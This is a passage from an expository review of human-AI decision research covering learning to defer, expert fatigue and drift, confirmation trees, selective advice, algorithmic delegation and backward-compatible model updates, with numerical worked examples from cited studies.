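A system can also combine deferral with advice. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses both an expert and what information to give that expert, such as a retrieved document or an extra test result. It makes both choices before seeing the information, which may carry a fee. For each expert, the best policy finds the option, including no information, with the lowest combined total of expected errors and fees. It then chooses the expert with the lowest total.

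A natural way to train such a system is to multiply a surrogate loss for choosing the expert by one for choosing the information, but this can pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has an expected loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The system should use the first expert without extra information. With one common surrogate, however, training compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 for the first expert with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 for the second. It picks the second because the first expert's score includes the 0.90 loss from an option the system should never use.

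The researchers propose a consistent alternative. It assumes that once the system has bought a piece of information for a training case, it can show that information to every expert and record their answers. This is easy when the experts are other programs but expensive when they are doctors.

### Queues, shifts and tired experts

Experts also have limited time. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a language model that answers questions and can send some of them to a queue for human review. Each deferral has a direct cost and also lengthens the wait for later questions. The best policy is to defer when the model's chance of being right is below

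1 − (total cost of one more deferral) / (cost of a wrong answer).

Suppose a wrong answer adds 10 to the total loss. If one more deferral adds 1 when the queue is empty, the system should defer whenever the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If it adds 4 when the queue is long, the threshold falls to 60%. The system may therefore defer a question when the queue is empty but answer the same question itself when the queue is long.

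In this setup, the system has to learn how reliable the language model is, but it finds out whether an answer was right only after it defers the question and an expert deals with it. A few lucky answers early on could therefore lead the system to stop deferring questions of that kind and never discover its mistake. To prevent this, the algorithm uses the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the data so far, which makes it defer more at first. The researchers prove that its *regret*, the total loss added by having to learn, grows only slowly with the number of questions. The setup accounts for the scarcity of human attention but assumes that the experts are always right.

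*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers experts who can err, come and go, and become more or less reliable. The system learns only whether the answer it used was right. Under the researchers' assumptions, regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the upper bound on average regret per case falls to a tenth with 1,000 times as many cases. Under a further condition, regret grows no faster than √T, and the same reduction takes only 100 times as many cases. To keep learning, the system must sometimes choose at random. In a clinic, that would mean occasionally sending a patient to a reader who seems less reliable, which many patients would reasonably refuse.

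People's accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. If accuracy drifts, the optimal rule has to compare the model's confidence with the expert's accuracy at that moment.

Mou and colleagues trained a system to decide when to leave a decision to an expert by giving it a running memory of whether the expert's recent answers were right. They simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real people who had labelled photographs. They also replayed 200 real answers from each of those people.

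| Person | Ordinary learning to defer (simulated) | Drift taken into account (simulated) | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| Second | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| Third | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

The gain for the third person's real answers could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning the typical pattern of decline. When the researchers withheld all feedback about the expert's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. A firm might therefore get most of the benefit from a timetable, without keeping records of each worker's accuracy over time, which Mou and colleagues warn could be used for surveillance.

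In a second test, with chest X-rays, the researchers based a simulated radiologist on a study of fatigue over the working week, but exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart. The size of the gain in that test is therefore little evidence of what a real hospital would gain. In all these simulations, the expert's accuracy depended only on the time, not on how many cases the system had deferred, but a real radiologist who receives only the hard cases may tire sooner.

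### Deferring part of a decision

A machine can also settle part of a task and leave the rest to a person. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) studied how to assign patients to appointments they would keep. Each task had 20 patients and ten two-patient time slots. The software assigned the patients it was most confident about and left the others to a person, who had two minutes to assign them.

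The researchers collected 6,400 such tasks from 800 participants, varying how many patients the software left to them. From the recorded results, they found that the best number was 18 of the 20, which gave better assignments on average than the software or the participants produced alone. It isn't surprising that people should handle most of the patients, because they saw accurate estimates of who would attend, while the software's estimates were deliberately inaccurate. The software helped by slightly reducing the number of patients people had to assign in limited time.

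The best number of patients depended on the participant. The top 40% did best with all 20, and the middle 20% did best with 15. The weakest participants did best with 18, even though they might be expected to need the most help. The researchers explain that these participants did poorly whenever they had more than ten patients, so the exact number made little difference.

In this design, the human has full control over the decisions for some patients and none over the decisions for others. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives people partial control over every decision. It scores the possible actions from 0 to 1 and lets the person choose only among those whose scores are within a set distance, ε, of the best. If ε is 1, the person may choose any action, and if it is 0, they can almost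 always choose only the one with the best score.

The researchers tested this with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out one burning tile, while the other fires could spread. The score was essentially the number of tiles lost, so lower was better. The AI playing alone did much better than unaided people. With ε at about 0.1, people using the system scored 29.65% better than unaided people and 2.31% better than the AI alone.

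The players' advantage over the AI is small but statistically significant, and they had no private information, since they saw the same map as the AI. The system removed their worst options, and they were apparently better than the AI at choosing among options it rated almost equally. They might have less room to improve on the choices of a stronger AI.

Narrowing the options avoids the problem of compliance, because people can't choose a bad option that has been removed. But a manager who learns in an interview that an excluded applicant is the best choice can't hire that applicant. Straitouri and colleagues' method reduces this danger by trying different values of ε and keeping the one with the best results, which would be a large value if people often had good reasons to choose an excluded option. Their evidence comes from a single game, where trying a bad value of ε does no harm, but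 a hospital would have to try the values on patients.

### Does the human decide deferred cases as before?

To train a deferral system, a designer needs records of the expert's decisions together with the correct answers. Mozannar and Sontag show that the records don't have to cover every case. In their test with photographs, they had human answers for only 5,000 images, so they trained a model on these to predict where the expert would err and used its predictions for 50,000 others. This method doesn't help when the correct answers are missing because of the selective labels problem, as they are for applicants a manager rejected.

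Even complete records show how people decided before the deferral rule took effect. The rule determines which cases people see, and Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that this can affect their accuracy. Madras and colleagues instead treat the human as a "fixed, unknown black-box" whose accuracy on a case doesn't depend on the rule.

Deferral rules can send people a skewed selection of cases. In one set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When three standard methods deferred about a tenth of all images, they deferred 38–48% of the images in that class. In another test, researchers made one type of galaxy rare in the training data, and that type's share of the images deferred by one method rose from 51% to 90%.

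Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to each classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Some received a balanced set and others a set dominated by one type. Those with a heavily skewed set were less accurate on the type they saw most often, whether it was smooth or not smooth. Research on airport screening would have suggested the opposite, that people miss whatever is rare. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect a mixture, so after giving the same answer many times in a row they begin to doubt answers that are correct.

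If this is right, the optimal rule is circular, because the rejector depends on the expert's accuracy, which depends on which cases the rejector sends them. A designer would have to remeasure the expert's accuracy after each change to the rule, as Hilgard and colleagues did when they changed how they presented their advice.

The problem is not always serious. The fact-checkers who received only the statements the machine was unsure about performed about as predicted, and those statements were a fairly good mix of true and false. The danger is greater when the machine is confident about one kind of case and defers mostly cases of the other kind.

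People may also draw conclusions from the deferral itself. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi and colleagues had people classify images that an AI had deferred. Telling people that the AI had deferred improved their performance, while showing them its prediction made it worse. The researchers doubt that these effects would recur with other data or more expert participants, but they conclude that a team's performance may not match an estimate based on people's past answers.

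Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, each treated differently. The clinicians decided the first three cases alone. In the other six, an AI estimated the probability of each cause, and some of its estimates were wrong. Roughly half the clinicians saw every estimate. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced all the wrong estimates and a few correct ones. The researchers knew the diagnoses when they chose which estimates to withhold. Real software would not, so it would choose less accurately.

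On the decisions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the AI's estimates. Deferral recovered part of this loss but changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. When the AI deferred on a condition, they were more likely to leave it untreated than when they worked without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice.

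These clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it defers. Some may still have taken a deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong. Others may have stopped looking once the AI had pointed to a different cause, as the doctor does in Chen and colleagues' model of testing. The unaided cases always came first, so fatigue may also have contributed. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may harm these patients more than overtreatment. A hospital that measured only the share of correct decisions would see the benefit of deferral but miss this harm.

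## Is it better to combine two judgments than to give advice?

Deferral withholds the machine's answer from the person in some cases. Another approach withholds it in every case, gets independent answers from the person and the machine, and combines them by a fixed rule. People then don't have to decide how far to trust the machine, which they do badly. But the rule uses only the two answers, so it loses any other information either has about the case.

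### A second human as tie-breaker

One such rule is the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A human and a machine judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human decides without seeing either answer.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary advice on the ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting who would be arrested again. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although in four the difference could be due to chance. The pooled estimate of the difference was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27.

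The advantage came from cases in which the AI disagreed with the first human.

| The AI's answer | Advised people who ended up right | Tie-breakers who were right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong | 80% | 47% |

Unlike advised people, tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend. They sided with the AI about twice as often when it was right, but also more often when it was wrong. The AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. At the rates in the table, advised people would get about 17 or 18 of the 34 right, and tie-breakers 21.

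If each human is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m.

The first term covers cases where the first human and the machine are both right. The second covers cases where the machine is wrong and both humans are right. The third covers cases where the first human is wrong and the second human correctly sides with the machine.

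Suppose the humans are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%. In 100 cases, the first human and the machine are both right in 56, only the human is right in 14, only the machine is right in 24, and both are wrong in 6. The second human decides the 38 disagreements and gets 70% of them right, or 26.6. The tree is right in 82.6 cases, more than a human or the machine alone. One person who received advice and behaved as in the table would be right in about 75.

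The comparison with advice has two weaknesses. Berger and colleagues calculated the confirmation tree's results by pairing people's recorded, unaided answers, so no one worked in a real tree. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and a machine had disagreed, and might decide differently, much as people did when told that a machine had deferred. The tree also uses more labour, because it needed a second human for 22% of cases in a set of book reviews and 49% in a set of hotel reviews, while each advised person worked alone.

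The extra labour doesn't explain all of the tree's accuracy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with a majority vote of three humans on six datasets. The tree was more accurate on each, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments. The tree also lets a hospital choose which errors to avoid. If the hospital sets the machine to call more tumours malignant, the tree will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms.

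The tree's accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the ties. Berger and colleagues ranked people by their unaided accuracy in the five datasets of *Beyond AI advice* where the same people worked with and without advice. For the weakest third, the tree was 17 points more accurate than advice when the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but one point less accurate than advice when the tie-breaker was another weak performer. A hospital should therefore save its senior doctors for disagreements. A clinic with only one doctor on duty has nobody to break ties, so it can use advice but not the tree.

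### When the machine alone does better

The tree overrules the machine only if both humans disagree with it. This helps when both humans are right and hurts when both are wrong. With independent errors, the tree therefore beats the machine only if

h²(1 − m) > (1 − h)²m.

In the worked example, the humans correctly overrule the machine in 9.8% of cases and wrongly overrule it in 7.2%. If the machine's accuracy rose above about 84.5% while the humans stayed at 70%, the machine would do better alone.

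In practice the limit is lower, because people tend to make the same mistakes. Tie-breakers in the ten datasets were right only 47% of the time when the first human was right and the machine was wrong, so these cases must often have been hard for people too. At the tie-breakers' actual rates, the tree in the worked example would be right in 79.6% of cases, slightly less often than the machine. In all six datasets of *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree.

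The problem is worse when people are weak at the task. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right 51% of the time and the machine 87%. The tree would be only about 69% accurate by the formula, which is still 6.6 points better than people did with ordinary advice in the actual data. But when people saw the machine's answer and were told how accurate it was, they were six points more accurate than the tree. In this task, telling people the machine's accuracy took less effort than getting a second opinion and worked better.

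Larger groups may make shared errors less damaging. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several humans and several AI models diagnosed written cases most accurately. Such groups need even more human judgments per case.

### What a combination needs to beat both

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask when a combination of human and algorithm can be more accurate than either alone. They divide cases into kinds and assume that, for each kind, the combination's average error lies between the human's and the algorithm's. A weight w measures how close it is to the human's. In their example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease in two equally common kinds of patient.

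| Kind of patient | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The combination has a lower error than the doctor or the algorithm alone because it relies more on whichever is better for each kind of patient, and because the differences between their errors are large. If the doctor's errors were 1.00 and 0.50 and the algorithm's were 0.35 and 0.65, each one's average error would be unchanged, but the same weights would give a combined error of about 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm's.

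When the human's average error H is at least as large as the machine's average error A, the general condition is

(H − A) × average of w < covariance of w with (machine's error − human's error).

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. In the table, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the combination beats both members. With the smaller differences, the right side falls to 0.100 and the condition fails. A fixed weight can never satisfy the condition, because its covariance with everything is zero. A combination also cannot beat both members if one is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. It can still beat both when they do badly on the same cases, provided that their relative advantage varies enough.

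Under the same assumption, a combination that beats both the human and the machine on average must do worse than the unaided human on some kind of case. If it improved on the human for every kind of case, the machine would also be better than the human on every kind, and the machine alone would be at least as good as the combination. In the table, the doctor's error for the second kind of patient rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the kinds correspond to racial groups, for example, decisions get worse for one group even though they improve on average.

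These results assume that the error of the combined judgment lies between the human's error and the algorithm's. That assumption fails if the correct grade is 3, the doctor gives 2 and the algorithm gives 4, because an average with fixed, equal weights gives 3. The confirmation tree can also violate the assumption, because the second human adds information. The results therefore apply best to a person who chooses between two answers, and less well to a rule that lets independent errors cancel.

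### Human judgment as an input to the algorithm

To vary the weight in this way, a designer has to know where the human adds something. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that seem alike to the algorithm. They start with a set of models that the designer could realistically use. A group S is *indistinguishable* to these models if, for every model f in the set,

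|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. In other words, none of the models' predictions says much about which cases within the group will turn out well. The designer divides all cases into such groups, and then uses past data to learn how the human's judgment relates to the outcome in each.

Suppose half the applicants in one group are good, and the software can't distinguish them from the rest. The manager likes 80% of the good applicants and 40% of the bad ones. Of every 100 applicants, the manager therefore likes 60, of whom 40 are good, and dislikes 40, of whom 10 are good. With the manager's judgments as input, the software can predict a 67% chance of being good for applicants the manager likes and 25% for the others, instead of 50% for everyone. The average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.208.

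Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that, in each group, this method's squared error is lower than that of any model in the set by at least four times the squared covariance between the human's judgment and the outcome, minus 2α. The covariance here is 0.1, so the reduction is at least about 0.04 if α is close to zero. If the manager's judgment is unrelated to the outcome in some group, the covariance there is zero and the system gives the judgment no weight.

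The researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms that looked for a collapsed lung. Three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms overall. But all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung for every patient in a group of 148. In that group, the first radiologist recognised 84.0% of the patients who had a collapsed lung and cleared 42.9% of those who didn't.

These rates imply that 106 of the 148 had a collapsed lung. The algorithms were therefore right for 71.6% of the group, while two radiologists were right for 72.3% and the third for 65.5%. Handing these patients to a radiologist would hardly have improved accuracy. The first radiologist's judgment was more useful as an input, because 79% of the patients for whom that radiologist reported a collapsed lung had one, compared with 49% of the others. The correct answers came from a vote of five other radiologists,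 which may have favoured the human readers. A better model might also have told these patients apart.

A human can add information even when the algorithm is clearly more accurate. In another test, people looked at photographs of groups and guessed whether each group had solved an escape-room puzzle. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the algorithm. People's guesses still helped to predict success within each subset of photographs that the algorithm could not distinguish from one another.

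The gains from combining judgments can be small in practice. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with internal bleeding. They sorted the patients into seven groups that simple models could not divide further. Physicians' decisions to admit or discharge added information in some groups, but using them as an input reduced the overall squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

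The groups also showed where physicians were most needed. A rule that left only one group to physicians would automate 86% of decisions. It would admit 53.6% of the patients who didn't need hospital care, compared with 77.0% under the physicians. But it would admit only 97.4% of those who did need it, compared with 99.7% under the physicians, and clinical guidelines set a minimum of 99%.

Grouping cases can improve ordinary advice too. One doctor may ignore a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, while another ignores it for patients over 65. Alur, Raghavan and Shah show that a single set of predictions can be close to the best possible for both doctors if the designer accounts for such habits when forming the groups. The result covers only habits that depend on recorded facts, so it doesn't help with a doctor who ignores the score because of something they noticed at the bedside.

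### Exchanging answers over several rounds

When a rule makes the final decision, it may be unclear who is responsible. In a confirmation tree, at least one human has always chosen the final answer, but the machine and a second human may outvote the first. Someone who must answer for a decision usually needs to make it themselves, and to be able to ask questions first. A judge who has to give reasons for a sentence, for example, can't just report that a machine and a colleague disagreed with them.

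A conversation allows this, but the two judgments are no longer independent. *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies exchanges in which a person names a few possible answers, the AI replies with its own list, and each can add comments or questions. The person may revise their list, continue for as many rounds as they like, and make the final decision.

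The method tries to limit two kinds of failure. One is *counterfactual harm*, where the AI leaves out a correct answer that the person already had. The other is a failure of complementarity, where the person has missed the correct answer and the AI doesn't supply it. The user sets a limit for each kind and can define each failure in more detail, for instance by counting harm only if the person named the correct answer twice in a row.

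The AI gives each possible answer a probability p and puts it on the list if 1 − p is no higher than a threshold. One threshold applies to answers the person has named and another to the rest. Once the correct answer is known, the method adjusts each threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (1 if the AI failed, otherwise 0, minus the permitted failure rate).

The threshold can't fall below zero. If the permitted rate is 5% and η is 0.1, a failure raises the threshold by 0.095, which makes the list longer, and a case without a failure lowers it by 0.005, so one failure offsets 19 cases without one. The researchers prove that after T cases the failure rate exceeds the permitted rate by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), or 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases in this example. The proof makes no assumption about how people behave, so it still holds if they change how they respond to the AI.

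In an experiment, 50 people each counted shapes in 20 cluttered images. They saw an image for one second, guessed a range of three consecutive numbers, and read a list of numbers from the AI. They then saw the image again for half a second, revised their range, and gave a final answer after reading a second list. With one version of the AI, people whose first range contained the correct number abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI's list included it and 35.3% of the time when the list left it out. With another version, people whose first range missed the correct number recovered it 35.8% of the time when the AI supplied it and 6.4% of the time when it did not.

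Harder images may have misled both the AI and the people, which would exaggerate these differences. People were randomly assigned to versions of the AI, which provides stronger evidence. Those whose AI had a 30% limit on harm abandoned correct answers more often than those whose AI had a 5% limit. The study had no group in which people and the AI answered independently and a rule combined their answers, so it can't show whether conversation works better than a confirmation tree.

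The guarantee covers the AI's lists but not the person's final decision. An AI could meet both limits by listing every possible answer, which wouldn't help the person choose. The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers and feedback on the correct one after each case. Because of the selective labels problem, a firm couldn't use the applicants it rejected to adjust the thresholds.

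## What happens when the human adapts to the machine?

Most of the designs described so far treat the person's habits as fixed. But a manager who has read a thousand recommendations may pay less attention to the next one. She may learn which applicants the software judges badly. She may also start to judge applicants differently, even when the software is off. Any of these changes can spoil a design that worked at first.

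### Attention

If people tire of advice, a machine might do better to advise them only when that is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* with 1,096 online participants. Each participant estimated how likely each of 50 real defendants was to break the terms of their release. Depending on their group, participants then saw a risk algorithm's estimate for every defendant, for some or for none, and could revise their own after seeing it.

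For one group, a second program controlled when people saw the algorithm's estimate. The researchers had trained it on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment to identify when the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's. The program's inputs were the defendant's record, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate. In the table, the score is 1 minus the average squared error, and the third column leaves out cases where the person and the algorithm already agreed.

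| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | How often they adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The last row is an upper limit, because the outcome isn't available to a real program in advance. The trained program showed the estimate in 37% of cases and correctly predicted whether the estimate would help in 74% of cases. People advised this way did slightly but significantly better than people who always saw the estimate, and about as well as the algorithm alone.

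People with selective advice also made a different mix of errors. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, they wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people with constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42%. A court that worried mainly about missing such defendants might therefore prefer constant advice.

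People followed occasional advice much more closely than constant advice, which Noti and Chen call a *scarcity effect*. The effect also appeared within the random group, where participants who happened to receive less advice were more likely to adopt it. Because advice in that group came at random, receiving it didn't indicate that the first estimate was wrong. But scarcity alone didn't improve decisions. The random group scored lower than the group with constant advice because its members often received advice when they didn't need it and went without when they did.

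If managers react in the same way, a pilot study that gives advice in only a few cases would overstate compliance. It would understate compliance if people responded more when a larger share of their cases came with advice, as in the model of judges described earlier.

Constant advice also changed how people judged cases before they saw the algorithm's estimate. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero. People without advice gave zero in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate in those cases than in others. People with constant advice almost stopped giving zero, while those with selective advice still did so in 11.0% of cases. By imitating the algorithm, people with constant advice had lost a habit that made their judgment a useful addition to it. Such imitation could also weaken a confirmation tree, because a doctor who has worked with the machine for a year may make the same mistakes as the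 machine even when its answer is hidden.

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model attention directly. In their model, the machine's advice is always correct, and a user follows it with probability θ, which measures engagement. If the user would have been right anyway, the advice was redundant, and engagement falls:

θ → θ(1 − η).

If the advice corrects a mistake, or the user ignores it and gets the decision wrong, engagement rises:

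θ → θ + (1 − θ)η.

With η at 0.3, five redundant warnings in a row reduce engagement from 100% to 17%. Suppose the user, working alone, would get the next case right only 30% of the time. An engaged user would always get it right with the machine's advice, but this user would do so only 42% of the time. The machine should therefore weigh the benefit of advice now against the attention it uses up.

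Steyvers and Mayer simulated 100 decisions that alternated between familiar tasks, which the user always got right, and unfamiliar ones, which the user got right 30% of the time without help. The user got 91% of decisions right when the machine planned ahead in deciding whether to advise, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. When the tasks switched at random, planning ahead beat constant advice by three percentage points. It had no advantage when the user got only 80% of familiar tasks right, because the best policy was then to advise every time. The model supports withholding advice only where people hardly ever need it. The researchers didn't test it on people. Noti and Chen's experiment doesn't show whether people tire of redundant advice in particular or of frequent advice in general.

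### Choosing what to hand over

People who can delegate learn which cases to give to the machine. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025), the human makes this choice, whereas in learning to defer, the machine makes it. The human sees some features of a case and the machine sees others. Cases that look the same to the human form a category, and she hands over a category if the machine's average error in it is lower than her own.

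In one of the researchers' examples, a shopping agent must set the most a user should pay for an item. Suppose the first four rows below give the right limits in dollars, and all 16 combinations of user need and market state are equally common. The user observes only her need, which determines the row, and the agent observes only the state of the market, which determines the column. The last two rows show the limits that two different agents would set.

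| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Need B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Need C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| *Best standalone agent* | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| *Best delegate* | 5.3 | 2.7 | 40 | 0 |

Errors are squared, so anyone who can't tell several cases apart does best by choosing the average of the answers for those cases. The standalone agent averages each whole column. The delegate leaves out need C because the user already knows that the answer for it is always 40. The next table gives the average squared errors.

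| | User | Standalone agent | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need A | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Need B | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| Need C | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| Need D | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Average, working alone | 204 | 202 | 268 |
| Average, together with the user | – | 54.5 | 5.3 |

With either agent, the user keeps need C and hands over the rest. The delegate performs worse than the other agent alone, but the user's team with the delegate has only a tenth of the error. Greenwood and colleagues show that the difference between the two teams can be arbitrarily large.

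To find the best delegate, a designer has to choose which categories to build the agent for. The designer can't make these choices one at a time, because including another row changes the agent's limits in every column, and so its errors in every other row. If the user sees ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 categories and more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to choose among them. The problem is NP-hard in general, as is choosing which facts to disclose. Fast methods exist for some special cases, such as when the human or the machine has only a few features that the other lacks.

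A company would more naturally release an agent, see what people use it for, retrain it on those cases and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this process always settles down, but it may settle on an agent that isn't the best. Suppose there are only two needs and two market states:

| | Market 1 | Market 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Need A | 0 | 10 |
| Need B | 9 | 18 |

The standalone agent sets limits of 4.5 and 14, with an average squared error of 18.1 for each need. The user's own errors are 25 for need A and 20.3 for need B, so she delegates both to the agent. Retraining on both needs produces the same agent. But an agent built only for need A would make no errors on it, and the user would handle need B herself. The team's average error would fall to 10.1. The company can't discover this from its usage data, which show users choosing the current agent every time.

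In simulations where the right action was a weighted sum of independent features, retraining came close to the best result as the number of features grew. Retraining is therefore sensible if the company judges the agent by the team's results. Judging the agent by how much people use it is riskier, because Greenwood and colleagues show that the most widely used agent can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

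### Updates that move the errors

The delegation model assumes that people know how well the machine does in each category. They have to learn this from experience, and each new version of the machine can make that experience misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its remaining errors are now on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting its predictions for these patients when she should start checking them.

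The researchers studied such updates with an online game in which workers sorted objects with the help of a program called Marvin. Accepting a correct answer from Marvin earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. A worker who rejected the answer had the problem solved perfectly but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so workers who accepted every answer would make nothing on average. To earn money, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

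A worker who has learned this perfectly earns $3.20 per 100 objects. Suppose an update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%, but all its errors are now on objects where she trusts it. If she keeps her old habits, she accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns $0.20.

In the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Workers did better after the update if Marvin made no new kinds of error. If Marvin did make new kinds of error, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, until they learned the new pattern. The game probably exaggerates the problem, because workers could know nothing about the objects and could judge Marvin only by its record, whereas a doctor may notice that a prediction about an elderly patient looks wrong.

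Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Ordinary retraining doesn't protect it. When they replaced models trained on 200 examples with models trained on 5,000, compatibility was between 40% and 76% on data about reoffending, credit and hospital deaths. Their remedy is to add a penalty for new errors. If L is the usual training loss on a case, the new loss is

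L + λ × [1 if the old model was right] × L.

A larger λ makes the new model more compatible. The first increases reduce its performance only slightly, but full compatibility can reduce it a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) adapted the loss to individual users, since an error matters less to someone who never meets that kind of case. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and performance by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. A company that knows where the new version errs can also tell people.

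### What people learn from the machine's choices

So far people have been learning about the machine, but they can also learn about the task. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from tests that an algorithm selects. Each test result has a true weight a in the risk, while the doctor gives it a weight h. The test results are independent of one another and measured on a common scale. The doctor's average squared error is then

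sum of a² over the tests left out + sum of (a − h)² over the tests used.

A test therefore helps only if the doctor's error about its weight is smaller than the weight itself. In the researchers' example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The first test is the most informative, but the doctor overrates it so much that using it makes the estimate worse. With all three tests the error is 0.2525, compared with 0.14 with no tests and 0.0925 with just the second and third. An algorithm designed to help only the current patient should leave out the first test.

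Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm always selects all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards. If it always leaves out the first test, the error is 0.09 for every patient, because the doctor never learns to use that test. Teaching the doctor therefore gives a lower total error over three or more patients. However, it exposes the first patient to a larger error for the benefit of later ones, and the model doesn't account for whether that is fair.

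Noti and colleagues prove that, if test results are independent, the algorithm can do as well as possible by selecting the same tests for every patient. The more weight it gives to future patients, or the faster the doctor learns, the more informative those tests should be.

*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) shows that a fixed selection can be arbitrarily bad when test results are correlated, as real ones usually are. A doctor who sees one result can guess another and will use that guess in the estimate. A false belief about a test can therefore do harm even if the doctor never orders that test.

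For example, suppose the algorithm may select only one of two tests, whose results have a correlation of 0.8. The doctor knows that the first test's true weight is 1. The second test is irrelevant, but the doctor also gives it a weight of 1 until she has used it once. The table shows her total squared error over 100 patients.

| Tests selected | Total error |
|---|---|
| First test for everyone | 64 |
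| Second test for everyone | 37 |
| Second test once, then the first test | 1.4 |

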